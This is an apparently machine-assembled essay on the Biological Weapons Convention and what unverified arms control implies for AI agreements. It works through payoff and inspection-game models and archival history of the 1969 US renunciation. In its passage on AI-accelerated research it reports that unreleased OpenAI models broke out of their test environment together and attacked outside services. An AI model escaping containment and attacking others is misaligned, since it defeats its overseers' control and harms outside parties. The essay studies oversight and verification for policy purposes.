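# Restraint Without Verification: What Covert Bioweapons Programs Imply for AI Agreements

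## The ban without inspections and why AI debates cite it

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty whose members promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons, meaning bacteria, viruses and toxins intended for hostile use. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, it has 189 member states and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspectors and no agreed routine for checking whether members comply. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and served as one of its three depositaries, but ran a large secret biological weapons program for about two decades afterwards.

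Both sides in the debate over international limits on artificial intelligence cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit anywhere. Its organisers answer the objection that rival powers would never agree by pointing out that Washington and Moscow joined both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention while they were Cold War enemies. They see this as proof that "cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a study of how states might check one another's AI work, lists the Convention among its case studies as a failure. The Soviet Union developed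 weapons in secret until defectors exposed it, and the Convention's procedures, which depended on members reporting on themselves, never detected the violation.

These two readings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the organisers of the Call are talking about reaching an agreement and their critics are talking about keeping one. A treaty signed during the Cold War is good evidence that enemies can reach an agreement, but not that they will comply with it. The organisers have since added that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 "went further", with a verification body that oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also want any AI treaty to have auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it, which the 1972 text lacks. The two sides still disagree about what to do if good verification proves unattainable, and whether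 a bare promise would then be better than nothing.

Some sceptics think an AI arms control treaty would be worse than nothing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours one because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that its own members do not. Their precedents are Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, though the Soviet bioweapons program would fit their argument at least as well. Their point about institutions is a strong one, since a country with independent courts and a free press finds it harder to cheat in secret. Their claim about China's intentions is much harder to test, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe a plan to break a treaty that does not yet exist.

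James Lewis, a technology fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reaches the milder conclusion in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for AI agreements are premature. Lewis argues that the major powers do not yet share a sense of the danger, that nobody understands AI well enough to set durable limits, and that verification would be difficult. Lewis would rather amend existing agreements, and says the Biological Weapons Convention may need a supplement.

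The treaty is also less unusual than these arguments suggest. Nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), whose researchers regard this as a deliberate political choice and a fragile one. The Soviet Union was not a typical member either. An essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sorts 44 states by their history: 18 probably never had a bioweapons program, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one at some point. Most of the 23 had abandoned their programs by the time they signed, so their record, though it looks good for the treaty, tells us little about how well the same promise would restrain a state that still wants bioweapons.

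### What members promised, and what they got instead of inspectors

Under Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile ends. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) describes this as a definition based on intent. The treaty does not list forbidden agents or set a quantity above which a stock becomes illegal.

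A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a government may run a whole defensive program on that basis. Growing the same culture violates the ban if the purpose is to load it into a warhead. Lawyers call technology with both peaceful and military uses dual use, and almost everything in biology fits that description. Lewis recalls that people working on early controls even considered restricting breweries, because the equipment that makes beer can also make biological weapons.

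The purpose test does not go out of date. The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed with AI next year would fall under it without any amendment. But because legality depends on purpose, an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has not yet found anything illegal. NTI regards the difficulty of proving intent as the treaty's critical weakness, and no instrument can measure what a flask of bacteria is for. Lewis contrasts this with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states that uses payload and range as its criteria. Outsiders can estimate a missile's range from a test flight.

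Instead of inspections, the treaty gives members two procedures. Article V commits them to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. Article VI lets any member ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and requires all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the treaty's depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, each held a permanent seat on the Council with a veto, so each could block an investigation of itself.

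Even without a veto, the process for pursuing an allegation is vague. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, were still recommending that members work out how to invoke Article V, how to refer an allegation under Article VI, and how investigators should examine a suspected facility. The Convention's support unit in Geneva then had three staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the treaty "essentially functions as a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". It was responding to President Donald Trump's declaration that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". AI is now both something states may want to limit by treaty and a possible means of checking compliance with the Convention.

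### Restraint, and the ways of checking it

People use "restraint" and "verification" to mean several different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. If one of two shop owners on a street closes on Sundays whatever the other does, that is unilateral restraint. If both agree to close, the restraint is reciprocal, because each takes on the same duty. If one owner says the shop will close on Sundays only as long as the other shop does, the restraint is conditional, and it ends when the other shop opens. An owner who lowers the shutters but serves customers through the back is committing a covert violation.

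The Convention is reciprocal in form but hardly conditional. Its members made a promise that holds in all circumstances, and one member's cheating does not release the rest. The nearest thing to a condition is Article XIII, which lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using biological weapons but not building them, was more conditional in practice because France, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind.

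Monitoring, verification and judging compliance are separate steps. Suppose a lease forbids pets. A neighbour who tells the landlord about barking is doing the landlord's monitoring, which means collecting information about what the other party is doing. Verification begins when the landlord makes a visit that the lease allows, after proper notice, and compares what is in the flat with what the tenant agreed to. If the landlord finds a water bowl and the tenant explains that a sister's dog came for the weekend, deciding whether that is a breach, and whether it is worth losing a tenant who pays on time, is a judgment of compliance. Between states that judgment is political, because governments weigh alliances, other negotiations and their own embarrassment along with the evidence. Two governments with the same evidence may therefore reach different conclusions.

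Revill and colleagues define verification as a "structured and systematic means" of giving members more assurance that the others comply and of investigating suspected violations promptly and impartially. They also separate the use of a biological weapon from the other offences. Use makes people sick, and the UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating it in the field. Secret development takes place in a laboratory that looks much like other laboratories. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's books, but the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, whom Revill and colleagues quote, writes that "biology defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies". Because a few cells in a vial can be grown into a full tank, an inventory is weak evidence of compliance.

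The definition refers to more assurance, not certainty, and states negotiate over how much is enough. An August 2026 article on AI in War on the Rocks, a journal of defence analysis, describes the 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban. Washington wanted seven visits a year to Soviet territory and Moscow would accept three. They never agreed on a number, and instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments, and left underground testing legal. A state that cannot get inspections can sometimes limit a ban to what it can detect without them.

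Weak verification also hurts members that comply. NTI notes that some parties to the Convention still suspect one another of developing bioweapons, or at least the capability to make them. A compliant state has no accepted way to prove its innocence, and rivals can mistake its defensive research, which is lawful under Article I, for preparation to attack.

### Why the same question arises for AI

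Developers build modern AI systems in training runs, in which they pass enormous quantities of data through a model and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The industry calls this computing power compute, and engineers often count it in individual operations, or FLOP. Because large runs need so many chips and so much electricity, some proposals for limiting AI set a compute threshold, above which a developer must declare a run or may not carry it out.

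Much of the recent alarm concerns AI that speeds up its own development. AI research consists largely of writing code, choosing which experiments to run and running them, and models now do a growing share of this work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate their research by 2028.

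The think tank describes two dangers in this. AI systems could gain abilities such as designing viruses or attacking computer networks before anyone has prepared a defence, and fewer humans would be watching as the next system was developed. It also points to an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment together and attacked outside services. It is less certain how much automation will speed up progress. As of August, the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its benchmarks. But a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer.

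More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Several companies and their leaders endorsed some form of it during 2026. Amodei's plan starts with a step that Anthropic takes alone and extends to coordination among governments, including authoritarian ones, where he concedes "the challenges of verifying compliance".

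Parties to a slowdown have a reason to cheat because complying puts them at a disadvantage. A company that holds back may lose customers, and a government may fear losing much more. If AI accelerates AI research, a small lead could widen by itself, making a few months of secret work worth more than in most technologies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as a reason for rejecting an outright pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The equipment is also dual use. A data centre that serves customers by day can train a new model by night, much as a fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax.

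Inspection is the obvious remedy, but according to the War on the Rocks article, each additional measure of assurance about AI may expose strategically valuable information, so two rivals who could both gain from verification may each refuse inspection. That would leave them with something close to the 1972 arrangement.

Making a promise that nobody can check and relying on one are separate decisions. A party that would hold back anyway gives up little by promising to, and its example may persuade others to do the same. A party that relies on a rival's promise goes without a capability or a defence because it believes the rival has done the same, and if it is wrong, it may find out late. So for biological weapons, and now for AI, each decision needs to be judged separately on the evidence.

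## What game theory predicts when cheating is hard to see

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who use it have to express each assumption about gains and losses as a number, which readers can then change to see whether and how the conclusion changes.

Suppose two rival states decide in each period, say a year, whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or race for it. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets −4. These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusions depend on their order and how far apart they are. The payoff for a state that races secretly while its rival holds back is still to be set.

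### When confidence in the rival is enough

Suppose that racing secretly while the rival complies has a payoff of 8, and let p be the chance that the rival complies. Holding back then yields 10p − 4(1 − p) on average, or 14p − 4. Racing yields 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2. Holding back is at least as good when 8p ≥ 6, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to comply. In this game, cheating on a rival who complies yields 8 instead of 10, so the only reason to race is fear that the rival is racing.

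Now suppose the payoff from secret racing is 12. Racing yields 10p + 2, and holding back matches it only if p is at least 1.5, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by cheating. Better intelligence about the rival's intentions could save an agreement in the first game, but only the prospect of later punishment can save one in the second.

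The threshold in the first game also depends on how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. If that loss is 20 instead of 4, the required confidence rises from 75% to about 92%. Two governments with the same opinion of a rival can therefore reasonably make different choices if one is more vulnerable.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the first game fits, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept the assumptions of those who favor a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and want to survive. But a rival that expects such an advantage has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI able to defeat a superpower's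 forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and even under control it would give a few people enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to.

This argument works well against someone who accepts both premises, which is all that Katzke and Futerman intend. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control, and doubts that its rival would dare to strike, may still value secret racing at 12. The two governments could also face different payoffs, in which case the one that fears the technology more would be relying on the one that fears it less.

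### How much detection deters a cheat

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the second game has a solution when it is repeated. Suppose a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff today, a discount factor of 0.9. Permanent mutual restraint is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, and permanent racing is worth 20. Both sides agree to hold back until one detects the other cheating, and then to race forever.

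A state that cheats for one period gets 12 instead of 10, an immediate gain of 2. If the rival notices, the value of the cheating state's payoffs from the next period on falls from 100 to 20, a loss worth 72 today. Cheating brings no net gain when 72 times the chance of detection is at least 2, which requires a detection rate of about 3% per period. The same threshold applies to a state that plans to cheat for as long as it can.

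That is an encouraging result for unverified treaties, since even a mediocre intelligence service might catch a large program 3% of the time. But it assumes that cheating brings only a modest, steady gain. Suppose instead that three periods of undetected cheating bring a decisive prize in the next period, worth 300, which represents everything the winner receives from then on. With 3% detection, cheating is worth about 233, compared with 100 for compliance.

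To find the new threshold, work backwards with a detection rate of one third:

- In the third period the cheat gets 12, then has a two-thirds chance of the 300 and a one-third chance of the 20 that permanent racing is worth. After discounting, that is worth 198.
- In the second period it gets 12, then the same odds of reaching the third period or of being left with 20, which is worth about 137.
- In the first period the same calculation gives almost exactly 100, the value of complying.

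The chance of detection must therefore be at least about 33% per period to deter cheating, roughly twelve times the earlier minimum. At that rate, a state that cheated anyway would escape notice for all three periods about 30% of the time. Cheating would be a bad bet, but a government that overestimates its own secrecy may still try it and succeed.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Detection needed per period |
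|---|---|
| No prize, as first described | 3% |
| No prize, next year counts half as much as this year | 25% |
| No prize, racing lasts only one period after detection | 28% |
| No prize, the rival acts on one detection in ten | 28% |
| No prize, false alarms in 5% of periods, each starting a permanent race | 9% |
| Prize of 300 after three undetected periods | 33% |
| Prize of 300 after six undetected periods | 17% |
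| Prize of 300 after one undetected period | 72% |
| Prize of 600 after three undetected periods | 47% |

Punishment matters as much as detection here, so the strategist Fred Iklé's old question of what follows detection is very awkward for arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, contends that Washington typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, the low threshold in the first row is far too optimistic.

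Another convenient assumption in the model is that a side does not notice when the other cheats, even though its own payoff falls from 10 to −4. That would be strange between two shops, since the cheated shop would see that it was losing customers. It is more reasonable for a hidden weapons stock, which may harm nobody until its owner uses it or makes a threat.

The time a cheat needs is what an agreement can most easily influence. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection theory, defines the "critical time" as the interval within which inspectors must find a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, uses this idea to compare types of agreement by how little each would add to the first defector's chance of winning the race.

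In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that the time available to respond to a breakout can shrink while everyone complies. Gan models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. In the baseline, compute doubles every six months despite the pause, so a country that breaks out later makes the same progress faster. The leader's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed for deterrence then costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

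Gan assumed the payoffs and calibrated the rest to a scenario, so the dates deserve little weight. The direction of change is more reliable because it follows from chips accumulating while research does not advance. An agreement that also limited the growth of compute would therefore push the dates back.

A single detection rate also hides differences between the routes a cheat could take. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance on the route where detection is least likely, because a rational cheat would choose that route. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but 10% of those in secret ones, the relevant figure is 10%. This leaves out the extra cost of the secret route, which might deter some cheats by itself, and the possibility that a cheat could split a violation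 into several small ones.

### Inspectors who choose when to look

So far, the chance of detection has been fixed. Real inspectors choose when to look, and cheaters consider the inspectors' habits when choosing when to act. Inspection games model this contest. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, contains an early example. Its inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, and must decide how to spread the checks.

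*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version of this game. In a small case, an inspector can make one visit in three months. The host sees the visit when it happens, gains 1 point by cheating in a month without a visit, and loses 1 if it cheats in the month of the visit. The inspector's best plan is to choose the month at random, with a probability of one quarter for the first month, one quarter for the second and one half for the third. The last month gets the most weight because a host that has already seen the visit can cheat without risk. Even under this plan, the host can gain half a point on average.

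This result improves if the inspector can commit to a random schedule by announcing it and proving that it is really random. Von Stengel shows that the host then behaves legally as long as any visit remains, and cheats once the last one has been used. The seven or three yearly visits that Washington and Moscow argued over in 1963 were a quota of this kind, so a host could count the visits and know when it was safe to cheat. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public random device determining when they take place.

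Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition for deterrence. A state gains from a violation if it goes undetected and is sanctioned if inspectors detect it. The state complies if the chance of detection is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the sanction. If the gain and the sanction are equal, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, and if the gain is nine times the sanction, it has to exceed 90%. On a bus with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking one ride in twenty is enough to make fare dodging unprofitable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that if breaking an enforceable agreement is worse for the violator than complying with it, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones.

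Raising the sanction is a less certain way to meet the condition than it seems. Spengler, of the University of York, recounts the political scientist George Tsebelis's finding that harsher penalties need not reduce offences when inspectors also respond to incentives. If a heavy penalty deters offenders, inspectors have less reason to look, and when they look less, offending becomes attractive again. The argument applies to inspectors who can choose to inspect less, so it is another reason to fix the frequency of inspections in advance.

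False alarms cause a different problem. Avenhaus considers tests that sometimes accuse a compliant state, at a cost to both sides. If the state always complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would prefer to stop verifying, and then the state would prefer to cheat. The only stable outcome therefore involves some cheating. Avenhaus restores compliance by having the inspector credibly announce that it will always verify and will accept a stated rate of false alarms. Inspectors would need to set that rate with particular care in a dual-use field such as biology.

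### Why access can block an agreement from both sides

All of these models assume that inspection costs money at most. Gan explicitly leaves the security risk of transparency out of the game. Coe and Vaynman (2019) focus on that risk in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals waste enormous sums on weapons that they could agree not to build. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, they argue, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

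Monitoring shows the other side more than whether a state is complying. In one model, one state might arm and another monitors it, and a workable deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that secret arming would probably not succeed in time, which sets a minimum level of access. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, any inspection that would reassure the monitoring state would reveal more than the host could tolerate, and no deal is possible.

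In the payoff model above, a decisive prize makes this worse. Suppose the most inspection a state can safely allow would catch a violation 20% of the time. That is plenty when deterrence requires a 3% chance of detection, but not when a decisive prize raises the requirement to 33%.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that breaks the deal leaves both sides where they would have been without one. The proof assumes that enough access can make detection certain. That may be true of missile factories, but it is doubtful for the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the legality of work depends on its purpose.

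Their historical evidence is strongest where the same governments treated different weapons differently. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could report on a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit air and land forces, where governments could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use and only intrusive inspection would have helped. Britain refused such inspection partly because it did not want others, including its ally France, to learn that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

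In the 1980s the same two superpowers moved from refusing inspections to accepting them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower access, including a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. So the maximum level of access can rise when instruments improve or when leaders change their minds about which secrets matter.

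Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in two centuries. That supports the claim that the tradeoff is common, but does not mean it caused 40% of arming, since other disputes might have prevented agreement anyway. They suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust it.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on AI verification, that software that helps inspectors find a forbidden training run can also reveal other information from the same data. For example, a record of when chips were out of service may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and a rival can store that record and analyse it later with a better system. Daley also notes that a state expecting a decisive lead has no reason to join an agreement. Better inspection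 cannot fix that, because this state is in the second game and expects the prize.

### What makes a signal of restraint believable

A state without a verified agreement can still try to show through its conduct that it is holding back. Announcing restraint proves little, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same announcement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. The paper is about restraint in using a capability rather than in building it, but the problem of being believed is much the same.

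Four kinds of cost might make a promise credible. A government can tie its hands, for example by making a public pledge, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It can spend money now that it will never recover, or commit itself to future expenses that it must pay whatever it does. Or it can hand over something valuable that it gets back only by keeping the promise. In one version, AI chips would sit in a foreign country. Americans could still use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

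In their model, spending that does not depend on later behaviour fails to show that a government is honest. An aggressive government gains even more than an honest one from being trusted, so it would willingly spend the same amount and wait. A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is larger than what an aggressive government hopes to gain. Both kinds of government would then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival could not tell which kind it faced but would not need to.

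Penalties for breaking a promise may not deter a state that has gained overwhelming power, because it might no longer care about its reputation and could find sums that seem huge today trivial. Governments also change, so the sincerity of the people who made a promise is weak evidence of how their successors will act. Both problems make steps that are hard to reverse more useful. The strongest would make the forbidden act impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals. A rival would also have to confirm that the known systems were as described and that no secret ones existed, which brings back the verification problem that the signal was meant to avoid.

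Visibility also matters for cheaper signals, such as a bond that a state in the second game would lose if others caught it cheating. If detection is certain, a bond of 2 cancels the gain from cheating once on a compliant partner. If the chance of detection is 10%, the bond must be 20 to keep the expected loss at 2.

Patell and Guest think the worst case is unlikely. Rivals may doubt that decisive AI power is possible, or that the United States wants to abuse it, in which case a modest signal could keep them from a preventive war. The payoff model gives this some support, but only in the first game, where a signal that raises a rival's confidence from 65% to 80% changes its best choice from racing to restraint. When secret racing has a payoff of 12, the same signal has no effect unless it also changes someone's payoffs.

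### Restraint that needs no partner

The analysis so far assumes that holding back alone is the worst outcome. If that payoff in the first game were 3 instead of −4, holding back would give a state 10 rather than 8 if its rival complies, and 3 rather than 2 if it does not. The state should then hold back whatever it believes about its rival, even without a treaty or inspectors.

Two kinds of activity fit this description. One is useless to the state that gives it up, such as building a weapon that adds nothing to its existing arsenal. The other endangers the state itself, such as growing a germ that could infect the troops who release it or escape from the laboratory. In both cases, a rival's cheating may give the state reason to improve its defences but not to copy the rival. This restraint depends on the state's own judgment, so a government that later decides the weapon is useful or safe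 loses its reason for restraint, and outsiders may not learn that it has changed its mind.

The argument is harder to apply when one country's project could also harm the other. Suppose two rival countries each have an AI project, and each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries. If both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. A country that stops alone reduces it to 10%, but it still faces the danger from its rival's project and gives up any benefits its own would have brought.

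Gan's model suggests that a leader could pause alone for a while without losing its place. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But when the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because the two countries end up side by side at a high and dangerous level of capability. The 12-month figure depends on Gan's estimate that the follower initially owes 81% of its progress to the leader, which comes from calibrating the model and has not been measured directly. If the follower does more of its own research, the leader has less time.

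## American renunciation and the Soviet program in the archives

The American decision to give up biological weapons is the closest historical case of unilateral restraint. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced their use and confined American biological research to defense, regardless of what other countries did. The United States then held stocks of the agents that cause tularemia, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalomyelitis in people, and of two fungi that attack rice and wheat. Two years later, the Soviet leadership ordered a new biological weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

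The American renunciation is much better documented than the Soviet program. Washington has declassified the memoranda in which officials debated the renunciation, and the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that collects such papers, published key ones during that year's deadly anthrax letter attacks. Moscow has released very little, so accounts of the Soviet program rely mostly on people who worked in it and on a few papers that left official custody. The fullest account, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), draws on both.

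### Why Washington gave up its germ weapons

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. National Security Council staff condensed the results for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that a small quantity of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could confine the effects or predict them well. Retaliating in kind against a germ attack would probably achieve nothing, they wrote, because the United States would need time to notice the attack and strike back, and the target population would then take more time to fall ill. They also considered germs redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

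Agents that only incapacitate people seemed useful mainly against a poorly equipped enemy that could not escalate, and then only if the United States used them first. The stocks also decayed, and replacing spoiled wheat rust took 16 tons a year, at a cost of $800,000.

The staff knew little about what other countries were doing. They called intelligence "necessarily very limited" and the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". This ignorance, which governments often treat as a reason to keep a weapon, mattered less here because officials thought the weapon would be no help even if the worst suspicions were true. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted more than defensive research. In the typed summary, every other agency agrees with Laird's office that research should continue for defense only, and someone added "except JCS" by hand.

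Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who had urged officials to abandon germ weapons, later testified that they could be much cheaper and simpler to make than nuclear ones, which put them within reach of small states and terrorists. He argued that the American program was "a serious threat to our own security" because its scientists were pioneering a technology that others could easily copy. His testimony is printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990).

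Meselson was speaking two decades later as an advocate of the ban. The fear of imitators is much less prominent in the October 1969 summary, which mentions only that almost any industrial country could make the agents. In both accounts, nuclear weapons had left biological weapons with no military role. Britain had reached the same conclusion and ended its own offensive program in 1956 (Samore 2021, *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty*). The same reasoning should have applied to the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons.

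Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, turned the decision into orders in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The memorandum limited biological work to research and development for defense, but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of agents when it was needed to decide what defenses the country required. In his public statement, Nixon mentioned only defensive measures, and the memorandum was top secret. The exception is sensible, since nobody can design a vaccine program without some idea of what an attacker might use. But a foreign intelligence officer who learned of it could reasonably wonder how far the offensive research went.

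The orders also left unclear whether they covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Toxins cannot reproduce, and chemists can synthesise some of them, so officials were soon disputing whether they counted as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping. Nixon settled the matter in February 1970 by renouncing toxins too, however they were made. By 1974 the government could report that it had destroyed its entire stock of biological agents, toxins and weapons and converted the facilities to peaceful uses.

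### A treaty that Washington could afford not to check

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and Nixon's decision associated the United States with the treaty's aims. For almost two years, Moscow insisted that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation in Geneva gave way and presented a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. Michael Guhin told Kissinger the same day that the draft looked very similar to the British text (*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*). He thought the Soviets had moved partly because they expected Washington to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

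Neither draft provided for on-site verification, and both relied instead on complaints to United Nations bodies, which might then investigate. That spring, Kissinger explained to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* why every agency accepted this. Inspection could work only if it was "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", the weapons were of questionable use, and the treaty would bind other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted on its own.

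This is the bind that Coe and Vaynman describe, except that the American side did not want inspections either. Samore, who coordinated American policy on the Convention's verification talks in the 1990s, says instead that the original British proposal included inspections, and that London and Washington dropped them because Moscow would agree to a treaty only without them. Kissinger's memorandum is better evidence because he wrote it during the negotiations and described both drafts as they then stood. Britain may have proposed inspections at first, but its draft had no on-site inspection by the time the Soviet draft appeared, and American agencies were not asking for any.

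The same officials took a much harder line on chemical weapons. A review that Nixon ordered in 1972 focused on how to verify a chemical treaty, and Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" in the margin of a paper on the options, according to the State Department. Two years later, the National Security Council staff said the United States would not begin meaningful negotiations until problems such as reasonable verification had been worked out. The Soviets were pressing for a complete ban that each side would check by its own national means, which was hardly weaker than what Washington had accepted for biological weapons.

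The United States stood to lose more by giving up chemical weapons than biological ones. American planners feared that Soviet troops might use nerve gas in a conventional war in Europe and put NATO at a serious disadvantage, and the Joint Chiefs wanted 18,000 to 20,000 tons of chemical agent to deter that. Agencies that valued a weapon more also tended to insist more strongly on verification. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favoured a ban on producing chemical weapons even though it accepted that nobody could reliably verify one in the Soviet Union.

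Fred Iklé, a strategist known for asking what follows the detection of a treaty violation, directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when the Senate considered the biological treaty in 1974. In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he conceded that verification would be difficult in relatively closed societies, particularly for the ban on development. He argued that the United States should join anyway because the weapons were morally repugnant and of dubious military use, and because widespread membership could discourage a secret arms race in a science that would otherwise stay open. He reasoned that the treaty took away no worthwhile military option and that "verifiability is therefore less important".

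Iklé also warned senators not to treat the treaty as a precedent for agreements where these special conditions were missing. People who now cite the Convention in debates about AI seldom repeat this warning, although it applies directly to AI, which few governments would call a capability of dubious value.

American officials judged germ weapons useless by American standards and assumed that others would agree. Nobody seems to have challenged this weakness in their reasoning at the time. They had good reasons for the United States to give up the weapons, but gave much less thought to whether a Soviet government might want them.

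### The CIA's forgotten toxin

The American government did not fully carry out its decision. In 1975 the CIA came across records of a project under which Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, had kept agents and toxins for the agency's possible use. People familiar with the project believed that the Army had destroyed this material with the rest of its stocks, but nobody could find a document confirming this. The CIA searched its laboratory storage and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

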